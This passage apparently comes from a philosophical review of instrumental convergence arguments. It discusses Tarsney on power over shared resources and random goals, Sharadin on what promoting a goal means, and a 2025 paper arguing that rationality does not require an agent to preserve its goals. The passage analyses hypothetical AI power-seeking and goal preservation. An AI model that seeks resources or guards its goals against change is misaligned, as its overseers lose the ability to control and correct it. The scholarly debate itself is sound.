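An agent can have power in this sense without taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but any of them could get a different topping just by asking, because the others would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Their power would begin to conflict only if they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way. Matter and energy are harder to share, because two agents can't burn the same log.

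Tarsney also left out agents with an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. He suspects that including them would not change the overall tendency if we know nothing about an agent's motives, since a dislike of power would then be no more likely than a liking for it. But he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. If developers can reliably train these systems to dislike taking control, we can infer little about their behavior from a theorem about random goals.

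### Chances of success and changing goals

Bostrom's thesis starts with the idea that some things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that this requires an account of what it means to *promote* a goal, and doubts that the existing philosophical accounts can support the frightening conclusions. One problem is deciding what to compare an action with. An hour spent gathering energy may improve the chance of making 32 paperclips compared with an hour of doing nothing, but reduce it compared with an hour of making paperclips. Gallow and Tarsney avoid this problem by comparing the agent's actual options with each other, as an agent must do when deciding whether more resources are worth getting.

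In another recent criticism, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is a separate item on Bostrom's list, but their argument also affects the case for resource-seeking, because Omohundro's reason for expecting a machine to protect its utility function was also the best reason to expect a satiable machine to remain satiable. If they are right, a robot that wants to win one game of chess could rationally let itself become one that wants to win as many as possible, and its designers would need some other way to keep its goal from changing.
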